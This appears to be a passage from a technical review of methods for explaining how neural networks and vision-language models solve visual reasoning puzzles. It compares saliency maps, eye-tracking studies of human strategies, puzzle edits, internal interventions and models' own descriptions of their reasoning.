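*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the tests discussed here. Its eight multiple-choice tasks include paper folding, mental rotation and finding a shared visual rule. People averaged about 80%. On paper folding, where chance is 25%, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.1%. These scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

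To find out why models failed, the researchers examined 20 written reasoning traces for each task. When the text referred to something in the picture, such as "option A" or "shape", less than 20% of the model's attention went to the object named. The average was 18% in a small sample that they scored formally. They concluded that the written reasoning was poorly connected to the image. But in the main text of the paper, they conclude instead that models can locate the relevant regions and then fail to reason about them.

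The second conclusion comes from another analysis, of attention to the answer options in 200 puzzles:

| Model's answer | Number of puzzles | Attention to the correct option | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87 | 24% | 16% to the wrong options, on average |
| Incorrect | 113 | 17% | 18% to the option it chose |

Attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34, or 0.41 after correcting for attention to uninformative background patches. However, the model favoured the correct option only in the puzzles it solved. In the puzzles it got wrong, it gave the correct option no more attention than the option it chose. The claim that models look in the right place and then reason badly depends on these failures, which do not support it.

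The first conclusion also has problems, because whether 18% is low depends on how large the named objects are. If an object covers 5% of the picture, 18% is more than three times what an even spread would give it, but if it covers a quarter of the picture, 18% is less than its even share. The analysis of answer options also used only the final layer, and a model may already have extracted the relevant information from the image by then. Mann and colleagues found that attention in LLaVA-1.5 sharpened in the second layer and spread out again in the last.

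One of the published numbers is also hard to reconcile with the rest. The model solved 87 of the 200 puzzles, or 43.5%, but the paper gives an accuracy of 35.7% for the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option. With a positive correlation, accuracy in that quarter should have been above average. The data do support a moderate link between attending to the correct option and choosing it. But the relevant regions also include the rest of the puzzle, such as the folded sheet of paper, and attention to the options does not measure whether the model found those.

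### Attention maps for an ARC network

Hu and colleagues also used attention maps in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* and took them as a sign that their network reasons about the task. The network outputs a grid directly and writes no text, so there are no earlier words to obscure how it uses the image. But the maps show only attention weights, and the claim is about the network's strategy for solving the task.

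Suppose a task requires copying a colour from one cell to another. Any network that solves it must use the first cell's colour, so strong attention between the two cells would be unsurprising, whether the network inferred the rule from the examples or relied on a pattern learned from similar tasks in training.

### Models whose weights are not public

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights and the values inside its layers. Outsiders can send images to o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro and receive answers, but they cannot run a backward pass or inspect the attention weights. The attention results in *Mind's Eye* therefore cannot cover these two models, even though its accuracy table includes them. A gradient map of an open model given the same puzzle would be evidence only about that model.

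Outsiders can still blank or replace a panel and record how often the answer changes. The model writes a new response to each altered puzzle, so this test includes the image's effect on the model's words.

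## From highlighted regions to a claimed solution strategy

When researchers use a saliency map to explain how a model solved a puzzle, they often leave most of the argument unstated. For the matrix of squares, the full argument would run like this:

1. The map highlights the two visible panels in the bottom row.
2. So the model relies on those panels.
3. So it combines them by finding the step from three squares to four and adding it again.
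4. So it solves matrix puzzles by continuing the bottom row.

Inferring that the model relies on the two highlighted panels assumes that the map is faithful for this image. This is the easiest assumption to check, because a researcher can blank the panels.

The claim about how the model combines the panels assumes that no other way of combining them would produce the same map. A saliency map gives one number for each region but doesn't show what operation combines the regions. Scores for pairs of panels can show that two panels interact, but not how they interact.

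The final statement assumes that the model treats other puzzles the same way. But each map describes only one image, and a network could continue the row when the shapes are simple and match textures when they are not. Averaging the maps of many puzzles would blend the two procedures.

Doubts about the individual steps add up. If a researcher gives each of the three inferences an 80% chance of being right, assuming the ones before it are right, the chance that all three are right is about 51%.

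### Different procedures with the same map

Suppose a network uses only three context panels of the matrix: the centre panel, which has three squares, and the panels above and to the left of the gap, which have four each. Let *c*, *a* and *l* stand for these three numbers. The network could find the missing number in either of two ways:

- Row-wise, it finds the step in the middle row, *a* − *c* = 1, and adds it to the panel on the left of the gap, which gives 4 + 1 = 5.
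- Column-wise, it finds the step in the middle column, *l* − *c* = 1, and adds it to the panel above the gap, which also gives 4 + 1 = 5.

Both procedures predict *p* = *a* + *l* − *c* squares, so they agree on every matrix. If one network used each procedure and both scored the answer panels in the same way, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and ablation would give identical maps for the two networks on every puzzle. The networks would differ only in an intermediate calculation, so a researcher would have to study their internal computation to tell them apart.

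### One procedure with different maps

The same example can also produce several maps from one procedure. Suppose the network gives an answer panel with *n* squares the logit

*s*(*n*) = −(*n* − *p*)²

and the only answer panels have four, five and six squares. Since *p* = 5, their logits are −1, 0 and −1, and the network picks five. Suppose also that the network measures dark area, so that each number can change slightly. The table shows the size of the gradient for each panel, ignoring sign.

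| Target output | Each of the three context panels | Answer panel with 4 | Answer panel with 5 | Answer panel with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of 5 minus logit of 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability of 5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

The logit of 5 is at its peak, so its gradient is zero everywhere, as it was for the matching pair in the same-different example. In the log-probability map, the context panels are dark because raising *p* slightly makes six more likely and four less likely by the same amount, and these effects cancel. Someone seeing this map would probably conclude that the network had compared the answer panels with one another and ignored the matrix, although it had worked out the answer from the matrix. If the panel with six squares had seven instead, the gradient on each context panel would rise from 0 to 0.48, even though the network would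 still predict the missing number in the same way.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about photographs. A map for "why a sports car?" can differ from one for "why a sports car and not a convertible?", and people may misread a map if they don't know which question it answers.

### How psychologists infer strategies from eye movements

For about 50 years, psychologists have worked on a similar problem with people who take matrix tests. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (von Gugelberg, 2026) recounts that Richard Snow recorded people's eye movements during Raven's matrices and then asked them how they had solved the puzzles. Snow identified two strategies. In constructive matching, people study the matrix, work out the answer mentally and then look for it among the options. In response elimination, they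 go back and forth between the matrix and the options, rejecting those that don't fit. Later researchers added a mixture of the two called isolate-and-eliminate, in which people find one rule, reject the options that break it, and repeat.

Researchers usually infer the strategy from three measures. The table applies these measures to two invented people who each take 50 seconds and spend 30 seconds of that time looking at the matrix. One looks at the options only once, at the end, while the other keeps switching between the matrix and the options.

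| Measure | Calculation | Looks at options once | Keeps switching | Sign of constructive matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle rate | Switches between matrix and options, divided by total time | 1/50 = 0.02 per second | 25/50 = 0.5 per second | Low |
| Time on matrix | Time looking at the matrix, divided by total time | 30/50 = 60% | 30/50 = 60% | High |
| Time to first look at options | Time before the first look, divided by total time | 30/50 = 60% | 3/50 = 6% | High |

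All three measures correlate with test scores. In the earlier studies that von Gugelberg lists, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to −0.68 for toggle rate, from 0.26 to 0.73 for time on the matrix, and from 0.35 to 0.70 for time to the first look. In von Gugelberg's own study of 300 people, the correlations were −0.44, 0.23 and 0.23, respectively. The raw number of switches had no consistent relationship with scores, partly because people who take longer have more time to switch.

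Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, also used the order in which people looked at the panels. They counted how often someone looked at all three positions in a row or column in succession. Adults who did this more often scored higher (correlation 0.41), and so did six-year-olds (0.63). The reliability of the gaze measures ranged from 0.27 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

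A correlation with scores does not show which strategy someone used, since able people might study the matrix longer for other reasons. Self-reports provide a partly independent check. In one study that von Gugelberg describes, a questionnaire sorted people into constructive-matching, response-elimination and mixed groups. The constructive-matching group spent more of its time on the matrix, took longer to look at the options, switched less often and scored higher than the others.

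Von Gugelberg and Troche (2025) point out in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* that asking people to report their strategy after each puzzle can change how they solve the next one. Self-reports can also conflict with gaze data. Adults in an earlier study reported using less constructive matching as puzzles became harder, but Niebaum and Munakata's gaze data suggested more use. Niebaum and Munakata think people may report only the strategy that finally gave them an answer.

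Experiments provide stronger evidence that the strategy itself affects scores. Niebaum and Munakata describe studies in which adults scored higher when they saw one row or column at a time, or when researchers taught them constructive matching and hid the answer options at first.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret gaze. When von Gugelberg and Troche tracked the gaze of 210 people through a matrix test, toggle rates suggested that participants used more constructive matching towards the end, but the time to the first look suggested that they used less. Time on the matrix showed no clear trend.

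Kucharský, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions*, sorted 612 recordings from 34 people by how often their gaze moved from each panel to each other panel. In one group of recordings people mostly scanned rows, and in another they mixed rows and columns, but no group clearly matched response elimination. They suggest that people may use response elimination only briefly, after another approach fails, and warn that very different gaze sequences can have similar transition frequencies. Niebaum and Munakata add that looking along a row and then a column does not guarantee that someone combined the two relations.

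### What a single saliency map leaves out

The two people in the table spent the same amount of time on the matrix and differed only in the order of their looks, so a heat map of total looking time could be identical for both. A saliency map also has a single number for each region, so a researcher cannot calculate a toggle rate or a time to first look from it. Many puzzle networks have nothing that corresponds to these measures, because they receive all the panels at once.

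A researcher could make an ordered series of maps, one for each layer of a network or each word of a written answer. A shift from context panels to answer panels across the series would not mean the same as a shift in a person's gaze, because later layers and words can reuse information from earlier ones.

The closest equivalent to gaze time on the matrix is the share of total saliency that falls on the context panels. In the example with three answer panels, this share is 75% if the target output is the logit of 5 minus the logit of 4, and 0% if it is the log-probability of 5. If we interpreted these shares like gaze time, we would classify the same network as a constructive matcher from the first map and a response eliminator from the second.

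Psychologists could also check the gaze measures against self-reports and training experiments. Researchers have no comparable evidence that a given saliency pattern corresponds to a given strategy in a network. A vision-language model can output a description of how it solved a puzzle, but that description may be wrong.

### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) investigated how often researchers test the strategies they infer from saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They studied agents that learn to play Atari games through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with points as the reward. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims in total.

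All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus. Forty of them also tried to explain what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the 21 claims that used gradient maps had such evidence. Some claims were also hard to test even in principle. One paper claimed that an agent had noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues could not see what experiment would disprove a claim about misunderstanding.

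They then tested three claims of their own on the games Breakout and Amidar. For each game state, they made one map from gradients, one from the effect of blurring small areas, and one from the effect of masking whole objects. To test the claims, they used Toybox, a version of the games that let them move objects or change the score and then redraw the screen. Blurring or masking, by contrast, can produce screens that never occur in the game.

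In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball reach the top layers, and researchers have often said that agents learn to aim for it. In one frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support this. To test it, researchers shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent was responding to the tunnel itself, the map should have stayed bright around the tunnel's new position. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Neither moving the ball and paddle as well nor mirroring the scene restored the original pattern.

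Atrey and colleagues concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location. This finding undermines the map as evidence that the agent had learned a general idea of a tunnel. The agent may still have aimed at the moved tunnels, since the experiment measured changes in saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball.

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player travels along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent used the score to guide its route, and tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways over the first 1,000 steps of the game.

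All four changes reduced the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early. Yet saliency on the score followed much the same pattern as in the original game. The table shows the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not reported |
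| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Same number throughout | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

For object masking, the four correlations range from 0.041 to 0.274. Even at the highest, changes in saliency account for only about 7.5% of the variation in reward changes. The paper's main text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives very small *p*-values for three of them. Those *p*-values are probably too low, because successive moments in a game are not independent. The weakness of the correlations matters more than their significance.

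Changing the displayed score affected how well the agent played, so the maps were right that its play depended on the score. But they could not show what the agent used the score for. The agent might have used it to keep track of its route, or an unfamiliar number might have disrupted the network.

In the game Amidar, enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that nearer enemies were more salient.

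| Map | Correlations in ordinary play | Correlations after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object masking | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Blurring | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for all five enemies |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency did not depend substantially on distance. Their statement that the two were uncorrelated in ordinary play is too strong, because the blurring maps showed a weak relationship in the expected direction for all five enemies. After they moved the enemies, the relationship on those maps remained significant for only one. As with the tunnel, they did not test the agent's behaviour directly, so the agent could have avoided nearby enemies even though the maps did not show it.

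### Turning a map into a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers write their claims in a fixed form:

{concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

A claim based on a saliency map can state what is salient, what the network has learned, and what behaviour should follow. For Breakout, the claim is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. For the matrix of squares, a researcher could write that the two visible panels in the bottom row are salient, so the network has learned to find the step between them and chooses the panel that continues the row. Because the claim names a behaviour, the researcher can test it by editing a panel. Even a correct prediction would not prove that the network has learned what the claim says, because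 another representation might lead to the same behaviour.

Overall, they recommend using saliency maps as an exploratory tool, to generate hypotheses that must then be tested with other evidence. For example, few people would have guessed that an Amidar agent pays attention to the score display, but the maps suggested it, and the experiment confirmed that the display affected play. Some hypotheses can also fail before anyone runs an experiment. If nearby enemies are no more salient than distant ones in ordinary play, there is little reason to run an experiment that moves them.

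### Later responses

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, objected that Atrey and colleagues still relied on people inspecting maps to form and test their hypotheses. They instead compared five methods automatically on 1,000 states from each of four games. In one test, they randomised the agents' weights. In a separate test, they blacked out or scrambled the screen, uncovered it starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the agent's original choice recovered.

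They found that the blurring method Atrey and colleagues used in the earlier study depended less on the network's output layer than simple masking did. Some of the weak results in the Amidar experiments could therefore come from this method rather than from saliency maps in general, though the gradient and object-masking maps did poorly too.

Huber and colleagues also noted that the outputs of many game-playing agents combine how good the current situation is with how much better one action is than another. A map of such an output can highlight something irrelevant to the choice of action, like White's queen in the chess example. They therefore scored the methods separately on each quantity, and found that performance differed considerably between the two.

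Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept the criticism that researchers rarely test their interpretations, and propose five safeguards:

- add up the saliency on each object instead of judging pictures by eye;
- compare agents under controlled conditions;
- check the findings against the agents' behaviour;
- follow the maps over the course of training;
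- repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

Beylier and colleagues use the same set of images throughout training, so any change in the maps must come from the network's weights and not from edges or other features of the images. This deals with one cause of misleading maps, but they say that saliency totals alone cannot establish whether an agent uses the highlighted objects, so behavioural tests are still needed.

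Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify an explanation without independent knowledge of how the system works. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a differentiable program whose memory contents and screens exactly match those of a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers can use gradients to estimate which byte of a game's code affects a given pixel, then check the result against the console's known design. The program has to use approximate gradients where the original console makes all-or-nothing decisions. Knowing the console's design can help researchers test saliency methods, but it does not reveal the strategy of an agent that plays the games.

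## Experiments that can confirm or refute a claimed strategy

An experiment can refute a claimed strategy only if other strategies would produce a different result. Removing part of a puzzle shows whether the model needs that part. Editing the puzzle shows which rule the model's answers follow. Altering a network's internal values can test individual steps of the claimed strategy. Researchers can also ask a vision-language model how it solved the puzzle, which is easier but gives weaker evidence.

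### Hiding the matrix

Removing the matrix from RAVEN problems revealed that a network could answer them without working out the matrix's rules. A "context-blind" network given only the answer panels came close to a perfect score. Małkiński and Mańdziuk explain that picking the panel with the most common attributes was enough.

This worked because Zhang and colleagues' program made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the correct panel, so that test-takers would have to notice small differences. Suppose the correct panel contains a large black square, and three of the seven wrong answers change its shape, two its size and two its shade. Five of the eight panels then contain a square, six a large shape and six a black one. Only the correct panel has all three of the most common attributes.

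A later dataset, I-RAVEN, keeps the matrices but generates the answer panels with a tree. In a simple tree, the program copies the correct panel with one attribute changed, copies both panels with a second attribute changed, and copies all four with a third changed. Each value of these attributes then appears in exactly four of the eight panels, so counting values doesn't identify the correct panel. Context-blind networks score no better than chance on I-RAVEN. On another repaired version, RAVEN-FAIR, a context-blind network scored 17.2%, where chance is 12.5%, so some bias remained.

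The context-blind result shows that RAVEN's answer panels alone are enough to find the answer, but not that every network trained on whole puzzles uses this shortcut. To test one network, a researcher could keep each puzzle's answer panels and replace its matrix with one from another puzzle. Unlike blanking the matrix, this gives the network only panels like those it was trained on. If the network still picks the original answer, it does not need the matrix, and any claim that it solves the puzzle by continuing a row is wrong, even if its saliency map highlights that row. If it picks the original answer only about one time in eight, it needs the matrix but could be combining the panels in many ways.

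### Edits that keep or change the rule

Suppose a map highlights all three rows of the matrix of squares, and a researcher claims that the network compares rows, meaning that it finds a rule that fits both complete rows and applies it to the bottom row. The answer panels contain one to eight squares, so the network can give any answer that a rival procedure predicts.

One edit swaps the top two rows. The correct answer is still five squares, because RAVEN applies the same rules to each row separately. Another edit adds a fifth square to the last panel of the middle row, so the complete rows now have 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 5 squares. Adding one square each time no longer fits both rows, but adding the squares in the first two panels to get the third does. The correct answer therefore changes from five to seven, even though the bottom row is the same.

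| Procedure | Original | Rows swapped | Square added | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a rule that fits both complete rows | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Find a rule from the middle row only | 5 | 5 or 7 | 7 | Same as with rows swapped |
| Continue the bottom row by itself | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Continue the right-hand column | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Add the panels above and to the left of the gap, then subtract the centre panel | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

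All five procedures solve the original puzzle, but only comparing both complete rows gives the answers 5, 5, 7 and 7. A network that ignored the matrix would pick the same panel all four times.

In a third edit, the researcher replaces the distractors by choosing one wrong panel as a decoy and making each of the other six by changing one attribute of the decoy. The decoy now has the most common attributes, so a network that uses the RAVEN shortcut should pick it, while a network that compares rows should still pick the correct panel.

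The researcher should decide before the test which results would refute the claim. For example, using 200 puzzles that the network solves in their original form, the researcher could reject the claim if swapping rows changes more than 10% of the answers, if the network finds the new answer in fewer than 80% of the puzzles with an added square, or if it picks the decoy more than 10% of the time. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but setting them in advance stops the researcher from counting every result as support. The cut-offs should also allow for ordinary errors, which the researcher can estimate by redrawing the puzzles without changing their content.

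A network that compares rows could still fail the added-square test because it cannot add, so the test should use only rules that the network already applies correctly in ordinary puzzles. Passing all the tests would not prove that the network uses the claimed strategy, because no edit to the matrix can distinguish two procedures that give the same answer on every matrix, such as the row-wise and column-wise calculations in the previous section.

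Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, replaced distractors in a test of vision-language models. Each model received two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, then chose between an image with the same pattern but new objects and one with familiar objects but a different pattern. The samples and the matching image each contained only one kind of shape, while the other option mixed shapes, so a model could have picked the uniform image without comparing patterns. When the researchers made both options uniform, the six models they retested chose the matching pattern at rates within two percentage points of their earlier ones, which ruled out this shortcut for those models.

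Another approach is to test the same rule on many different images. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 ARC-style tasks with ten test grids each and gave them to language models as text. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. One correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the rule.

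Missing one grid is only weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule. A model that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong would solve all ten in only about 35% of tasks. The wrong grids could help tell these slips from shortcuts, because a shortcut should produce errors that fit some other rule. Mondorf and colleagues also trained the small vision network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* on the new tasks. It fully solved 2% of them with three examples per task and 58% with 24. They suggest that with only three examples, the network may learn partial rules or shortcuts.

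### Changing a same-different network from the inside

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of vision transformers, in which each token starts as one patch of the image. They compared their main network, pretrained with CLIP on captioned photographs, with four networks pretrained in other ways and one without pretraining.

They trained the networks on two tasks. In the simpler one, an image contains two objects, and the answer is "same" if both colour and shape match. In the harder one, an image contains two pairs of objects. The network must decide whether each pair matches and then whether the two pairs have the same relation. If one pair matches and the other does not, the answer is "different". The CLIP network and one pretrained with a method called DINOv2 scored at least 97% on new images in both tasks.

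In the first half of the CLIP network, patches mostly attended to other patches of the same object. Attention between the two objects of a pair then peaked at layer 5 or 6, followed in the harder task by a peak in attention between the two pairs. This order suggested a perceptual stage that describes each object, then a relational stage that compares them. Because attention weights don't reliably show what a network uses, Lepori and colleagues tested the two stages by changing the network's internal vectors.

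To test the perceptual stage, they used interchange interventions, which work like this for an image of a red square and a blue square:

1. Run the network on this image, for which it should answer "different".
2. Run it on a second image that contains the colour needed to make the squares match.
3. Copy only the part of the internal vectors that represents colour from the second run into the first.
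4. Check whether the answer changes to "same".

An automated search found the parts of the vectors that represent colour and shape. In the early layers, editing these parts could change either property without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, the edits worked no better than chance, which suggests that the network had already used the object descriptions.

They then tested whether the comparison worked only for colours and shapes that the network had seen. They took an image of two objects that differed in colour and gave both the same invented colour vector. The answer often changed to "same" when the invented vector was the sum of two real ones, and sometimes when it was a blend, so the comparison did not depend on memorised objects. It did not work for vectors of random numbers.

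The clearest evidence for the relational stage comes from the harder task. Lepori and colleagues found directions in the network's vectors that represented "same" and "different". At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reliably made the network treat that pair as different. Adding a direction that the pair already had produced little change. The experiment changed no pixels and does not depend on image gradients, which can be zero for a matching pair. A saliency map that highlighted both objects could not have shown that the network calculates an intermediate judgement about each pair.

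Another experiment varied how networks were trained. Without pretraining, a network scored 76.5% on new images in the simpler task. Training it to represent colour and shape separately raised its score to 94.6%, while training it instead to attend first within objects and then between them raised its score to 93.9%. In the harder task, the network stayed at chance unless it had both kinds of training, which together raised its score to 94.1%.

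Lepori and colleagues found the two stages in only some networks. A network pretrained with DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, did not show them clearly in the harder task. The researchers mention criticism that the search method can be flexible enough to find patterns the network does not use, and they ran a control experiment to address it. They did not identify the exact components that carry out each stage, and they expect practical tasks to need much more complex processing. Their objects fitted exactly within the patches, which made the interventions easier than they would be on most puzzles.

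### Information that a network contains but does not use

Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this with a vision transformer that counted squares and rectangles perfectly. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the total from individual tokens. They also copied tokens between images with different totals to see which tokens changed the answer.

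In the final layers, probes could read the total from an object's token more than 90% of the time, but copying that token had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet copying an object's token could change the answer from one to two. Lepori and colleagues similarly found that their probes remained accurate in layers where adding a direction no longer changed the network's judgement.

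Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's internal vectors grouped ARC-style tasks by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving objects. The grouping remained when they compared only tasks with similar-looking grids. They observed the vectors without changing them, and they describe the link between the grouping and the model's behaviour as correlational. They propose testing this link by shifting a task's vector towards a different group.

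### Interventions in vision-language models

Minegishi and colleagues extended this work to models that answer in text. In the middle and later layers of larger models, representations of images with the same pattern became more alike than those of images with the same objects. They copied the output of one attention head at a time between two versions of a question that had the answer options in opposite positions, to find which heads affected the choice. They then set the most influential heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero and measured how often the model chose the matching pattern, over 60 judgements per condition.

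| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% (chance) | 100% |

The model needed these heads to answer directly, but they might not compare patterns. Reversing the options also reverses the letter of the correct answer, so a head that only carried the chosen letter could have the same effect. A test on ARC tasks, shown as images, counts somewhat against this explanation, because the answer there is a grid rather than a letter, and removing the three heads still reduced accuracy more than removing three random ones.

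When the model reasoned in writing, it did not need the heads. Minegishi and colleagues do not know how it reached the answer in that case. An accurate account of how a model answers directly may therefore not explain how it solves the same puzzle when it reasons in text.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for attention heads associated with eight kinds of step, including recognising objects and drawing inferences. They split 1,409 questions into smaller ones, labelled each by the kind of step it required, and used probes to find the relevant heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the 10% of heads most associated with inference left 1% of inference answers correct, compared with 85% after suppressing the same number of random heads. Suppressing heads associated with a different kind of step did less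 damage, so the effect was at least partly specific to the inference heads. These results help locate the parts of the network that a kind of step depends on, but inference covers many procedures, and the test does not identify which one the model used.

Other researchers have intervened on more specific relations. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes interchange interventions on five models to study how they track which object is where. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports that researchers can extract vectors representing visual relations and use them to change a model's relational knowledge and to solve analogies involving relations the model was not trained on. When a model's weights are not public, outside researchers have to rely on edited puzzles and the model's own descriptions.

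### Asking the model

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) asked five models to describe each of 209 puzzles and then solve it. The puzzles included matrices and sequences made from pictures of real objects. A language model judged each description against a reference that people had checked. The language model agreed with human judges 93% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

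| Model | Descriptions judged correct | Right answer after a correct description | Right answer after an incorrect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12% | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% | 88% | 88% |

The three older models usually answered wrongly when their description was incorrect, but an incorrect description made almost no difference to the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models may have used details that they left out of their descriptions, or the judge may have rejected descriptions that were good enough. The result for each of the two comes from only about 30 puzzles, but together they suggest that a strong model's description is a poor guide to the information it used.

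Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave the three older models a correct description that did not reveal the rule. On sequence puzzles, this raised Qwen's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 3. Qwen's improvement suggests that it had been missing visual details, although it may also process text better than images. In another test, when OpenAI's o3 could crop, rotate and otherwise process the images with code, its accuracy on puzzles with geometric shapes rose from 34% to 50%. The test could not show how much of this gain came from inspecting the image and how much from extra computation. The researchers warn against treating any one of these signals as a direct measure of what a model computes.

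Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for a rule and an answer on 480 simple ARC-style tasks. They sorted the rules by whether these matched the designers' intention, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or did not fit the examples. In one task, the intended rule concerned the position of some coloured cells, but o3's rule picked out the colour with the largest code number. This rule worked only because of how the arbitrary code numbers happened to be assigned.

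When the models received the grids as text, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 19% of Claude's. For people, who saw the grids as pictures, the figure was about 7%, but the researchers could not classify another 19% of the human rules. When the models received pictures, they sometimes stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. For example, o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of tasks but produced the correct grid in only 29%, so a wrong answer does not show that a model failed to find the rule.

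In more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the stated rule matched the grid that the model produced. They treat this as evidence that the rules are reasonable guides to the models' reasoning, but a model could reach the same grid by another procedure and state a rule that also fits the grid. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times each, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

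A model's stated rule is more useful when treated as a prediction to test. In one task, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Its stated rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, and in every example that was the bottom shape's colour. A researcher could redraw the test grid so that a shape higher in the stack fills the smallest share. If Claude chooses that shape, its answer follows the rule, but if it still chooses the bottom shape, the rule does not explain its answer.
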